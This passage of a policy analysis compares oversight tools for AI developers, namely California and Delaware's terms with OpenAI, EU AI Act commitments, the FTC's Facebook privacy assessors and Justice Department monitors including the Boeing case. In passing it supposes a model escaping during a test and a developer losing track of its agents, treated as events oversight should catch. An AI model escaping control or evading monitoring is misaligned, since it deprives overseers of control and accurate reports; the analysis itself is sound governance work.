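- the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release;
- the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see all the information its directors get.

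These terms give real power to a committee inside OpenAI, but give the states much less insight into the company. Under the California agreement, senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" and give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain major changes, such as a change of control. Bonta can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review those changes, but the experts have no right to test models or read safety logs. The agreement does not require OpenAI to report safety incidents, so under its terms OpenAI could have waited for the next quarterly meeting to discuss the Hugging Face attack.

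*Not For Private Gain*, a campaign whose authors include a former OpenAI employee, had opposed the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal. But it pointed out that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and that a document defining the safety committee's powers was not public. The agreements required only one more nonprofit director to be separate from the company's board within a year. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) also raised doubts about the nonprofit's independence, and OpenAI did not answer CalMatters' request for details of the safeguards.

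California has the clearer way to enforce its terms. OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. But the agreement sets no fines. If OpenAI sidelined the safety committee, Bonta would have to sue, prove the breach and ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. OpenAI would risk contempt only if it then disobeyed that order. Bonta also kept the state's existing powers over charities, and his agreement not to object was conditional on OpenAI's information being accurate.

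Delaware's announcement mentions no court or penalty. Jennings made the commitments a condition of not objecting, and would probably enforce them through the attorney general's power to sue on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries. Delaware considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". Jennings has said the office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### How these routes compare with a consent decree

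A US consent decree requires a complaint alleging a legal violation, and the EU's antitrust and platform procedures require at least a suspected one. Article 93(3) may require less, because a developer could offer commitments about a systemic risk before anyone accuses it of breaking the act. The states did not have to allege wrongdoing, but they had leverage only because OpenAI wanted something from them. No charity controls any of the other companies that signed the White House accord, so attorneys general would have to find a different legal basis for similar terms.

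None of these routes is reliably fast. The quickest DSA case took 105 days (EU Reporter, 2024), and the commitment was unusually simple. TikTok agreed to permanently withdraw from the EU a rewards program that the Commission feared was addictive. *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* (PubAffairs Bruxelles) describes a slower case, in which the Commission accepted the commitments about 21 months after opening the case and TikTok then had up to another year to carry them out. Delaware's review of OpenAI took just over a year. A US judge can sign a decree on the day the government files its complaint, but only after the investigation and negotiations. In the FTC's Facebook case, about two years passed between the start of the investigation and the judge's approval in 2020.

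The public learns little about the evidence under any of these arrangements. A consent decree usually comes with a public complaint, and a judge can ask questions before signing, but most of the documents stay in the government's files because there is no trial. The two states published their terms with OpenAI but not the evidence behind them. Article 93 does not require the Commission to ask for public comments, although it must do so in antitrust cases. Even the developer has no right to see the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings, so a developer that offers commitments early may settle before it has seen all the evidence.

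The Commission itself can see far more than the others. The AI Act gives it the right to examine a model, whereas a US monitor needs an access clause that the company has agreed to.

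## The Facebook privacy orders and their outside assessors

Facebook has twice agreed to let an outside assessor examine how it handles users' personal information. Under its 2012 consent order with the FTC, the company and its accountants largely decided how the assessor would work. The 2019 settlement specified in detail what the assessor could demand and had to report. Because the company and the regulator stayed the same, comparing the two orders is a rough test of whether stricter terms produce better oversight.

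### The 2012 order

The FTC's original eight-count complaint accused Facebook of misleading users about, among other things, how much of their information it shared with advertisers and app developers, and who could still see their photos after they deleted their accounts. Facebook settled. The order, as summarized by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to maintain "a comprehensive privacy program" reasonably designed to address privacy risks. An outside professional had to assess the program after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, according to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*.

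FTC officials described these assessments as serious audits. David Vladeck, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would check that Facebook and Google, which had a similar order, were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". Jim Kohm, an enforcement official, expected an audit to take as long as six months and said the agency did not want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp their procedures". Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, compared these promises with the published assessments and called the results "woefully inadequate".

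Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which used a method called attestation, in which a company's managers make assertions about their privacy program and the assessor looks for evidence that the assertions are true. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) explained that its program had nine assertions, supported by 61 controls. Facebook had written both the assertions and the controls. Gray quotes a security expert who compares this kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete builds the bar and chooses its height, and the certifier confirms that the athlete cleared it.

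PwC's professional standards also required only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, so a written policy often counted as proof, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. In an example Gray cites from another security expert, an assessment checks whether the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an audit tries to set up an account with a weak one.

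PwC also left out part of the business. When FTC staff asked in June 2015 how it had dealt with companies that Facebook had bought, PwC answered that it had excluded affiliates that operated independently, although it tested Facebook's controls where those affiliates used them. The affiliates' names are redacted in the public copies of the letters, but Facebook had completed its purchase of WhatsApp eight months earlier. PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left Facebook to forward it to the FTC, though it offered to speak to the agency's staff directly. The FTC had to ask about acquisitions again two years later.

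### A favorable report during the Cambridge Analytica affair

In 2014, an app on Facebook could collect information about its users' friends, even if those friends had never used it. A few hundred thousand people installed a personality quiz, its developer obtained data on more than 80 million users, and the data ended up with the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica (Swift, 2021, *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*). Facebook found out in 2015, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. Journalists revealed the scale of the episode in March 2018.

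PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", as the Daily Herald reported. Facebook knew about the data transfer for more than half of that period. The published copy is too heavily redacted to show whether Facebook told PwC.

PwC's conclusion may have been right by the assessment's own criteria. Facebook had deliberately built the feature that gave apps access to friends' data, so no control had to fail for the quiz to collect it. An assessor could find all 61 controls working and never ask whether users understood what data their friends' apps could access. Gray similarly argues that FTC privacy cases usually concern something the company overlooked or did not properly disclose, which an assessment based on management's assertions will rarely find.

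The White House accord could have the same weakness, because an auditor could truthfully report that an AI company meets its own minimum standards even if they are far too low.

### The 2019 complaint and the $5 billion penalty

On 24 July 2019, the Justice Department sued Facebook on the FTC's behalf and filed a settlement the same day. Five of the six counts alleged violations of the 2012 order, and the last alleged a new deception. According to the government:

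- Facebook told users that they could limit posts to their friends, but it also let the developers of their friends' apps see those posts;
- it promised to end this access starting in 2014, but some developers kept it until June 2018;
- it enforced its rules less strictly against developers who brought in a lot of revenue;
- it implied to about 60 million users that facial recognition was off unless they turned it on, when it was on by default;
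- it used phone numbers for advertising that people had provided to secure their accounts.

The government also alleged that Facebook still did not know how much data it had improperly given to developers, or which developers had it. If so, no assessor could have learned either by asking management. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The Justice Department's *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019) explains how the government justified the figure. The FTC counted about 900 million views of Facebook pages that carried allegedly deceptive statements and treated each view as a violation, so the penalty was about $5.56 per violation. The previous record for an FTC civil penalty was $168 million. Facebook's payment was nearly a quarter of its 2018 profit after tax.

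The settlement consisted of a stipulated order, which contained the penalty and kept the court's power to enforce the deal, and an attached FTC order, which replaced the 2012 one. The Justice Department received the same rights as the FTC to approve the assessor, obtain the assessments and investigate compliance, so a company that had good relations with one agency would still have to deal with the other.

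### The new assessor's rights and duties

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) contains the final text, and many of its clauses respond to a recognizable problem with the PwC assessments.

No finding may "rely primarily" on management's assertions, and the assessor must sign a statement confirming this. Each assessment must also identify the documents, tests and interviews behind its findings and explain why they are sufficient. The word "primarily" still allows the assessor to give management's account some weight, but a finding now needs other evidence as well.

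The order also changed what the assessor has to report. PwC gave an overall opinion that the controls worked, but the new assessor must judge how effectively Facebook has carried out each part of the required privacy program and identify "any gaps or weaknesses".

Another clause requires Facebook to disclose all material facts to the assessor and forbids it to misrepresent any. Concealing another incident like Cambridge Analytica from the assessor would itself violate the order. Facebook must also provide all relevant information and material in its possession, unless it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege. This access clause is broad enough that an AI developer bound by the same words would have to hand over the logs of a test in which its model escaped. But it does not expressly give the assessor a right to interview employees or use the company's systems directly.

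Facebook must report leaks to the assessor without waiting for the next assessment. Once it confirms that a third party has probably obtained or used the information of 500 or more users in violation of its rules, it has 30 days to tell both the assessor and the FTC. It must then send updates every 30 days until it has fixed the problem. Facebook knew about the Cambridge Analytica leak for more than two years before the public did.

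The order also covers design decisions, which an attestation could easily miss. Before Facebook launches or changes a product, it must review the privacy risks. For riskier launches and changes, it must record which safeguards it considered and why it rejected any of them. The assessor receives these reviews every quarter, along with a list of all Facebook's privacy decisions. With such a list, an assessor in 2014 would have had a decent chance of noticing that apps could collect friends' data.

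Facebook still selects the assessor. The FTC must approve the choice, but the same requirement in 2012 did not prevent PwC's favorable reports. Facebook can now remove an assessor only if a majority of a new privacy committee, made up of independent board members, votes to do so.

The committee must meet the assessor at least once a quarter, partly without managers present, and must review the assessor's independence. To protect the committee's members, Facebook had to amend its charter so that removing one for doing the job in good faith takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled more than half of the votes but less than two-thirds.

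PwC had answered the FTC through its client, Facebook, and the order only partly ended that arrangement. Facebook, not the assessor, submits each finished assessment to the agency, though Gray had proposed that assessors report to the FTC directly. But the assessor has to keep its working papers for five years and give them to the FTC within ten days of a request. It cannot withhold them on the grounds that they are confidential, contain trade secrets or are legally privileged. The order also names WhatsApp, the most important business that had operated separately, as part of the company covered by the privacy program and the assessments.

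The timing changed less. The first assessment covers the program's initial 180 days, and later ones cover two years each, as before. The assessor has 60 days after each period to finish. A software company can change a lot in two years, although the quarterly reports and meetings help. The order lasts 20 years, and that term restarts if the government files a court complaint alleging a violation, unless the complaint fails.

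Zuckerberg also has to certify every quarter that the privacy program complies with the order, and a false certification could lead to civil or criminal penalties. But the order lets him rely on certifications from subordinates and on summaries of the privacy reviews, so he could sign a false certification in good faith.

### The dissents and the judge's approval

These clauses regulate how Facebook makes and documents decisions about privacy. They put few direct limits on how much data it can collect, which was one of the main objections to the deal. The FTC approved the deal by three votes to two. Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that it did not change the advertising business that gave Facebook a reason to collect so much data. Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter would have taken both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court.

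Both dissenters also opposed the release, the part of the settlement that protected Facebook from further claims. The release covered every violation of the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including any that the government didn't know about, and extended to the company's officers and directors. It also covered any other consumer protection claims under the FTC Act that the agency knew of by that date.

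The three commissioners in the majority replied that a judge would have been very unlikely to impose a penalty near $5 billion after a trial. They added that Congress had not given the FTC "free rein" to decide how companies may use data. Meta (2024), as Facebook is now called, quoted both statements back to the agency.

Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement on 23 April 2020, nine months after the parties filed it. He found the alleged conduct "stunning" and wrote that it raised doubts about whether privacy law was adequate, but he considered this a question for Congress. The court's job was to decide whether the deal was fair, reasonable and in the public interest, without assuming the government could have proved its case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wanted a larger penalty and suggested the government should have made Facebook give up WhatsApp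 and Instagram. Kelly answered that a judge should not take over the executive branch's decisions about enforcing the law.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also noted that EPIC and other outsiders have no right to enforce the order. If an assessor finds serious problems and the government does nothing, nobody else can take Facebook to court for violating the order. However, Judge Kelly warned that the court might not accept a similar agreement if new allegations arose, as Bloomberg Law's *Facebook's Record $5B FTC Settlement Wins Court Approval* (2020) reports.

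### What the new assessor found

The consulting firm Protiviti became the new assessor. Its first report, from June 2021, ran to 230 pages and covered the six months ending in April 2021. The public has seen parts of it because the news service MLex requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

Protiviti found that Facebook had made "meaningful progress" and that its program was "logical and appropriately comprehensive". But it also found gaps and weaknesses, which it said showed "that substantial additional work is required". One weakness was that Facebook still needed to "fully establish and mature" its independent standards and oversight on privacy, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Its details are redacted, but it seems that the people in charge of privacy did not yet have enough authority over the product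 teams.

Facebook's chief privacy officer gave a more favorable account of the same report in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021), writing that the assessor had recognized the company's "high level of access and cooperation". Protti listed three areas for improvement: the privacy organization's oversight role, the way employees assessed and documented risks, and the use of technology in safeguards. Facebook agreed with all three and considered them normal for a complex program at an early stage.

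Swift's article shows that Protiviti also tested whether outside apps could get around Facebook's technical limits and rules, which is close to the problem PwC had missed. But the published copy leaves out how Protiviti ran the tests, and even how many documents it read and how many people it interviewed. Meta said the FTC had decided on the redactions, with input from the company and the assessor, to protect confidential commercial information. The order's requirement to list the evidence therefore helps the government judge the assessor's work, but does very little to help anyone else judge it.

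### The FTC's allegations in 2023

On 3 May 2023, the FTC ordered Meta to explain why the agency should not tighten the existing privacy order. One of the FTC's three main allegations, which relied heavily on Protiviti's findings, was that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy program. The agency based this on its staff's conclusion that the worst deficiencies and the "sheer number" of gaps posed "substantial risks to the public" (quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three*, 2023).

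The other two allegations, which the FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* sets out, were about particular products:

- In April 2018, Facebook announced that apps would lose access to a user's data if the user hadn't opened them for 90 days. In some instances, it kept sending them nonpublic information until June 2020.
- Facebook told parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could communicate only with contacts the parents had approved. Coding errors allowed some children into group text chats with unapproved people between June 2018 and July 2019, and into group video calls during two shorter periods.

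Accounts of the case sometimes mix up the FTC's claims with those of Protiviti, the assessor. Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023) runs Protiviti's findings together with the FTC's own phrase about substantial risks. EPIC's *Coalition Letter re Order to Show Cause and Proposed Order* says Protiviti described "widespread violations". In the passages that are public, however, Protiviti wrote that the program needed much more work but did not accuse Meta of violating the order.

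The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed to give the assessor far more power by barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor had confirmed in writing that its privacy program complied with the order and had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023) argues that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The requirement would give Meta a strong reason to fix gaps quickly, but also to argue that they were not material. It would also be very hard for an assessor to report a gap, because doing so would block Meta's launches.

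### Meta's answer

Meta's public response of April 2024 is 179 pages long, and its separate reply to the FTC's preliminary findings is 847 pages, most of them redacted. Meta disputed the FTC's power to change the order without the company's consent and denied that it had violated the order.

Meta mainly argued that a gap in its privacy program is not a violation of the order, because Protiviti had also measured the program against industry best practices and Meta's own internal policies. For example, the order required privacy training for employees. Meta also trained interns and temporary workers, and it argued that the FTC then faulted it for how many of them had finished. Meta added that many of the gaps concerned paperwork or rare exceptions, and that the FTC had not connected any of them to actual harm to users.

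Meta also argued that the findings were out of date, because they covered the first six months of a 20-year program and Meta had since drawn up plans to address every one. It quoted the assessor's next report, from mid-2023, which found no gaps or weaknesses in the vast majority of safeguards and described Meta as "effectively addressing previous weaknesses". According to Meta, the FTC issued its allegations hours before the assessor was due to preview these findings for the agency's staff.

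Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, and Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general who has worked as a corporate monitor, supported Meta's side in expert reports filed with the response. Soltes argued that the number of gaps is a poor measure of a compliance program. Thompson argued, as Meta summarizes it, that a company should expect regular testing to find gaps. If an assessor finds none, that should raise doubts about the program or about how closely the assessor looked. This point is reasonable, and it is also a good criticism of the reports PwC wrote for Facebook.

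Meta's reading of the order is less convincing. Meta argued that the order defines a satisfactory program by listing its components, and that it had put all of them in place. But the order requires those components "at a minimum", a phrase Meta's summary leaves out. The order also requires safeguards that control the risks Meta identifies. Meta had to design those safeguards itself, so it can't dismiss every weakness in its procedures as a failure to do something the order didn't require.

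On the other hand, the order requires the assessor to look for gaps and Meta's managers to present plans for fixing them, so gaps were clearly expected. If every gap were a violation, Meta would probably have been in violation from the first day, and companies in its position would want assessors who write as little as possible. A more sensible test is whether the gaps were serious and whether Meta fixed them promptly, but outsiders can't apply that test because the relevant pages are redacted.

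### What better access revealed, and how long it took

The new terms seem to have produced a more critical report. PwC's published opinions were favorable, both in its first assessment and in the one that covered the Cambridge Analytica period. Protiviti reported substantial shortcomings in its first assessment of the program, on which Meta says it spent billions of dollars.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to better access. PwC also had the documentation of Facebook's controls, but it did not have to list weaknesses or explain why its evidence was sufficient. Protiviti's duty to do both may have mattered as much as its right to see more. Protiviti also examined a program that Facebook had just rebuilt, which was likely to have more problems than an established one.

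Meta says it disclosed the two product failures itself, and the assessor does not appear to have discovered either one. Meta told the FTC about the Messenger Kids errors before the 2019 settlement and about the 90-day problem after the judge had approved it. Both began while the 2012 order was in force, and Facebook had fixed the Messenger Kids errors before Protiviti started work. Under the better terms, the assessor mainly found weaknesses in how the company managed privacy, which could have led to harm later.

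Even this took a long time. The parties announced the settlement in July 2019, and the judge approved it nine months later. Facebook then had 180 days to set up its program, which had to run for another 180 days before the assessor could assess it. The report reached the FTC almost two years after the announcement. The agency made its allegations 22 months later, and Meta says it heard nothing from the FTC for nearly a year of that time. By the time the FTC made the allegations, Meta had already fixed many of the problems Protiviti had found, according to its response.

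## Monitors in Justice Department settlements

When Protiviti found gaps in Facebook's privacy program, Facebook's own managers planned the fixes. A monitor in a Justice Department criminal settlement usually has more influence, because the company must adopt the monitor's recommendations unless it persuades prosecutors not to require them. But the department has recently shown little interest in using monitors.

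### From appointment to final certification

The department's Criminal Division, which handles many of the largest corporate cases, follows a procedure that its then head, Galeotti (2025), set out in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*. Prosecutors need approval from their supervisors and the head of the division before agreeing to a monitor. The settlement must state the monitor's responsibilities and term, and how the two sides will choose the monitor and any replacement.

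The company proposes three to five candidates about 20 business days after signing the settlement and names its first choice. Each candidate must certify that they have no stake in the company and have not worked for it in the past two years. The company must promise not to hire the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one to a standing committee of officials, which includes an ethics officer. The committee's choice goes to the head of the division and then to the office of the deputy attorney general, the department's second-ranking official, for final approval. The two sides aim to finish within 60 business days, so a company may operate for about three months before its monitor starts.

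Attorney-client privilege does not protect what a company tells its monitor, because the monitor is not the company's lawyer. Winston Taylor's *Building Trust From Day One* (2026), a law firm's guide to monitorships, describes how this affects the **work plan**, which sets out what the monitor will examine and when. Companies seldom mind questions about their structure and procedures, but they often resist questions about the original wrongdoing or current whistleblower complaints because they fear the monitor will reopen a settled case or expose confidential legal advice. A detailed work plan can settle some of these arguments early by tying each request to a future improvement.

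The first review usually takes several months. The monitor reads documents, interviews employees and tests the company's controls, then sends a report with recommendations to the company and the prosecutors. Recent agreements have commonly given the company about five months to adopt the recommendations. The company can object that a recommendation is impractical or too expensive and propose an alternative. If the company and the monitor cannot agree, prosecutors decide.

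A three-year monitorship typically has two follow-up reviews, in which the monitor checks whether the company has made the changes and whether they work. At the end, the monitor certifies whether the compliance program is reasonably designed and carried out to prevent and detect the kind of crime that led to the settlement. The company's leaders have to personally give a similar certification. If prosecutors aren't satisfied, the agreement usually lets them extend the monitorship.

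### Who can order the company to cooperate

Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) or a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), only prosecutors, not judges, can put pressure on the company, by threatening to extend the agreement or to pursue the original charges.

After a guilty plea, the judge can make cooperation with a monitor a condition of probation. In 2025, for example, two shipping companies, Eagle Ship Management and Eurobulk, pleaded guilty to pollution offenses and received court-appointed monitors, according to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). Prosecutors still influence the choice of monitor. The department's Antitrust Division has a policy for recommending candidates to the judge or the probation office (Assefi, *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases*, 2025). But a plea agreement can also keep the monitor under the prosecutors'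 control and exclude the monitor's recommendations from the conditions of probation.

A civil consent decree gives the judge the most direct authority, which the judge can enforce by punishing contempt. Court-appointed officers have overseen the Teamsters union under such a decree since 1989, when it settled a government lawsuit over its ties to organized crime. Law360's *Teamsters Set To Shed Federal Monitors After Judge's OK* reports that a judge approved an agreement between the union and the Trump administration to ease that oversight. They needed the judge's approval, whereas prosecutors can end a monitorship under a DPA without anyone's approval.

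### *Fokker* and the limits on judges

A DPA passes through a court, but in *United States v. Fokker Services* (2016) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the idea that a judge can insist on a monitor before approving the agreement.

Fokker Services, a Dutch aircraft services company, had told US authorities that it might have violated sanctions by supplying customers in Iran, Sudan and Burma. In 2014, prosecutors filed a charge along with an 18-month deferred prosecution agreement, and the company agreed to pay $21 million to settle the criminal and civil cases. Judge Richard Leon refused to approve the deal because he thought it was far too lenient. He would have expected a larger fine, a longer term and a monitor whom the court trusted.

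Leon relied on a phrase in the Speedy Trial Act. The act normally requires a criminal trial to start within 70 days, but it stops the clock during a DPA "with the approval of the court". Leon read this as permission to judge whether the deal was good enough. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, for these reasons:

- The Constitution leaves decisions about whom to charge, and whether to drop a charge, to the executive branch.
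- The conditions in a DPA are part of that decision, because prosecutors use them to determine whether the company has earned a dismissal.
- Congress would have to speak much more clearly before a court could assume that it meant to give judges control over such decisions.
- The judge's approval therefore concerns the delay. A judge can check that the agreement is really meant to let the company show good conduct, and is not a trick to avoid the trial deadline.

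The court also explained that guilty pleas are different because a judge who accepts one has to convict and sentence the company, and so takes part in the result. Under a DPA the judge does neither, and never adopts the terms as the court's own.

Another argument for this rule is practical. A judge who rejects a DPA cannot make prosecutors try the case, and they might drop it instead. The drawback is that nobody outside the department checks whether the terms are adequate. If an AI developer had a DPA, a judge could not add a monitor or widen the monitor's access to test logs, even if the judge thought the agreement was useless without that change.

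Another appeals court applied similar reasoning in 2017 to a dispute over a monitor's report on the bank HSBC. A third, the Fifth Circuit, held in 2023 that trial judges cannot review the substance of a DPA. It has not decided whether judges could ever set one aside, for instance because prosecutors negotiated it illegally.

### Department policy from 2008 to 2025

Because judges can't require a monitor in a DPA or an NPA, the department's policy largely determines which companies get one. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) describes how that policy has changed.

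Craig Morford, the acting deputy attorney general, issued the first general guidance on monitors in 2008, when monitorships were under growing scrutiny, partly over conflicts of interest in how monitors were chosen. Morford told prosecutors to weigh a monitor's benefits to the company and the public against the cost and the effect on the company's operations. He also required each part of the department to set up a committee to consider candidates. Further memos in 2009 and 2010 added detail to the selection procedure and dealt with disputes between monitors and companies.

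Later changes mostly concerned how readily prosecutors should use monitors. In 2018 Brian Benczkowski, who headed the Criminal Division in President Trump's first term, told prosecutors to favor monitors only where there was a "demonstrable need". In 2021 the Biden administration's deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, withdrew any suggestion that monitors should be the exception. *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) gave prosecutors ten factors to consider, with no presumption for or against a monitor. It also committed the department to diversity in selecting monitors, which later caused trouble in the Boeing case.

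Galeotti replaced this with a narrower policy on 12 May 2025. Prosecutors must now consider four things:

- the risk that the company will commit further crimes that significantly affect US interests;
- whether a regulator can already provide enough oversight;
- how good the company's compliance program and culture are at the time of the settlement;
- whether the company has tested its controls and can keep testing and updating them.

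The policy also restricts monitors once they are in place. Every settlement must cap their hourly rates. The monitor must submit a budget for the whole job with the first work plan, and an updated estimate before each review. Prosecutors must approve that estimate before the review can begin, and the monitor needs further written approval to spend more. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors must all meet at least twice a year, partly to prevent what Galeotti calls "monitor overreach".

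The budget rules address a real problem. According to Morgan Lewis, monitors used to have what some called a "blank check", because companies were afraid to complain about the cost and prosecutors were reluctant to interfere. Regular meetings could also help a monitor whom the company is ignoring. But the budget rules make it harder to follow up on an unexpected discovery. A monitor who found that an AI developer had lost track of some of its agents might need much more testing than the budget covered, and would have to justify it to prosecutors first. A cap on hourly rates could also be a serious obstacle, since the few people who can inspect the most advanced models can earn a great deal elsewhere.

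### How many companies still get a monitor

Gibson Dunn found that the Criminal Division imposed no monitors in 2025. The regional US Attorneys' Offices, which did not then have to follow the division's policies, imposed none either, although a few settlements involved outside consultants or auditors. These figures leave out monitors appointed by judges, such as those in the two shipping cases.

Other counts differ a little. Winston Taylor counts five new monitors for the division's Fraud Section in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025. But Gibson Dunn dates the monitorship of Raytheon, a defense contractor, to 2024, and Tonolli, who was one of the section's managers in 2025, confirms that no settlement that year included a monitor. Winston Taylor may have put Raytheon's monitorship in the wrong year.

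Older monitorships continued, but few of the companies reporting to the Fraud Section had monitors. The Department of Justice's *Fraud Section Year In Review 2025* reports that 39 companies had reporting obligations in 2025, of which six had independent monitors and 33 reported on themselves. The department also ended some monitorships early that year, including one at the mining and trading company Glencore.

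There seems to be no published count of new monitorships for 2026 yet. The Fraud Section released its 2025 figures in January 2026, so its 2026 figures may appear soon. In May 2026, Winston Taylor expected the number of new monitorships to remain very low for the rest of the Trump administration.

Most companies with continuing obligations now write their own compliance reports. For example, the phone company TIGO Guatemala signed a two-year deferred prosecution agreement over bribery in November 2025 and paid about $118 million. Prosecutors decided against a monitor because the company had improved its compliance program and would report on the program periodically (Mondaq's *DOJ Issues First FCPA Deferred Prosecution Agreement Under New Guidelines*). Self-reporting costs much less than a monitor, but it leaves prosecutors relying mainly on the company for information about its own compliance.

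Companies that report their own crimes have an even better chance of avoiding a monitor. Under the Criminal Division's 2025 rules, a company that narrowly missed the conditions for avoiding charges would normally get a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) without a monitor. In March 2026, the department replaced these rules with its first department-wide policy on corporate enforcement and self-reporting, according to AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

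### Boeing, from no monitor to a consultant

The Boeing case shows what can happen when a company breaks its agreement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about a flight-control system involved in the crashes. They filed a three-year DPA the same day. Boeing admitted responsibility, agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines, and promised to improve its compliance program.

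Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement did not include a monitor. Prosecutors explained that the misconduct had not been widespread and that senior managers had not taken part. The company would report on its own progress.

Relatives of the victims challenged the deal because prosecutors had not consulted them. In February 2023, Judge Reed O'Connor agreed that the government had violated their rights but held that he had no authority to supervise the DPA. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that he also found the facts did not show that Boeing was a continuing threat to public safety. Eleven months later, two days before the DPA was due to end, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight.

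In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the DPA. It cited Boeing's failure to "design, implement, and enforce" a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations, rather than the panel itself, according to the timeline in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing disputed this. A monitor might have noticed such a failure much earlier, though one appointed to prevent fraud would not necessarily have inspected how Boeing attached panels to its planes.

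That July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million penalty and accept a monitor for three years. O'Connor rejected the plea on 5 December 2024 over its terms for the monitor. The agreement required the department to consider diversity when choosing one, and O'Connor thought the choice should depend only on competence. He also objected that the court had almost no role. The government would select the monitor and receive the reports, and he could not require Boeing to follow the monitor's recommendations as a condition of probation.

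Judge O'Connor could reject Boeing's plea agreement because it required him to convict and sentence the company, but he couldn't write a better one. He scheduled a trial for June 2025, but in late May the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked him to dismiss the charge.

The NPA was worth about $1.1 billion, including the $243.6 million penalty, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million that Boeing had to spend on its own compliance, safety and quality programs. It replaced the monitor with an "independent compliance consultant". Gibson Dunn compared the consultant's terms with those of the monitors at Glencore, Raytheon and TD Bank:

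| Term | Recent monitors | Boeing's consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The company proposes three candidates and the department chooses or asks for more | Boeing chooses, with the department's approval |
| Length | Three years | Two years |
| Work plan | The monitor writes it and the company can comment | Boeing and the consultant write it together |
| Testing | The monitor usually runs its own tests | The consultant helps Boeing assess itself and observes Boeing's tests |
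| Access | Facilities, systems, employees and records | The agreement does not address it |
| Reports | The monitor writes them | The consultant writes them with Boeing's input |
| Recommendations | The company must adopt them unless the department agrees otherwise | Boeing decides, but must give a reason for refusing |

The missing access clause is the most serious weakness. If Boeing refuses to show the consultant a document, the agreement gives the consultant no clear right to see it. Old Dutch Mustard, a condiment company that violated the Clean Water Act, got stricter terms in 2025 than Boeing did. According to Gibson Dunn, Old Dutch Mustard's consultant serves for five years, has full access to records and staff, and makes recommendations that the company must follow.

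O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Fortune, 2025). He called the department's argument that it might lose at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and top lawyer had signed a confession to every element of the crime (The Texas Lawbook). But under a 1975 precedent, he could refuse a dismissal only if it was clearly contrary to the public interest, and he concluded that this one was not.

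The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026. The court held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the law on victims' rights did not let it review whether the dismissal served the public interest. It also confirmed that prosecutors had been free to pursue Boeing for any federal crime once the company broke the DPA, and that they can still revive the old charge if Boeing breaks the NPA. In May, the court declined to rehear the case (Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

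Boeing paid more money for breaching the DPA but avoided both a conviction and a monitor. O'Connor had rejected a plea deal partly because its monitor would not answer to him, and the case ended in an NPA that had no monitor and that he could not reject. His decision isn't the only explanation, since a new administration had taken office in January 2025 and the department signed the NPA less than three weeks after Galeotti's memo. But the case shows that prosecutors can respond to a demanding judge by choosing a type of settlement that the judge has much less power to refuse.

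### Prosecutors' guidance for AI companies

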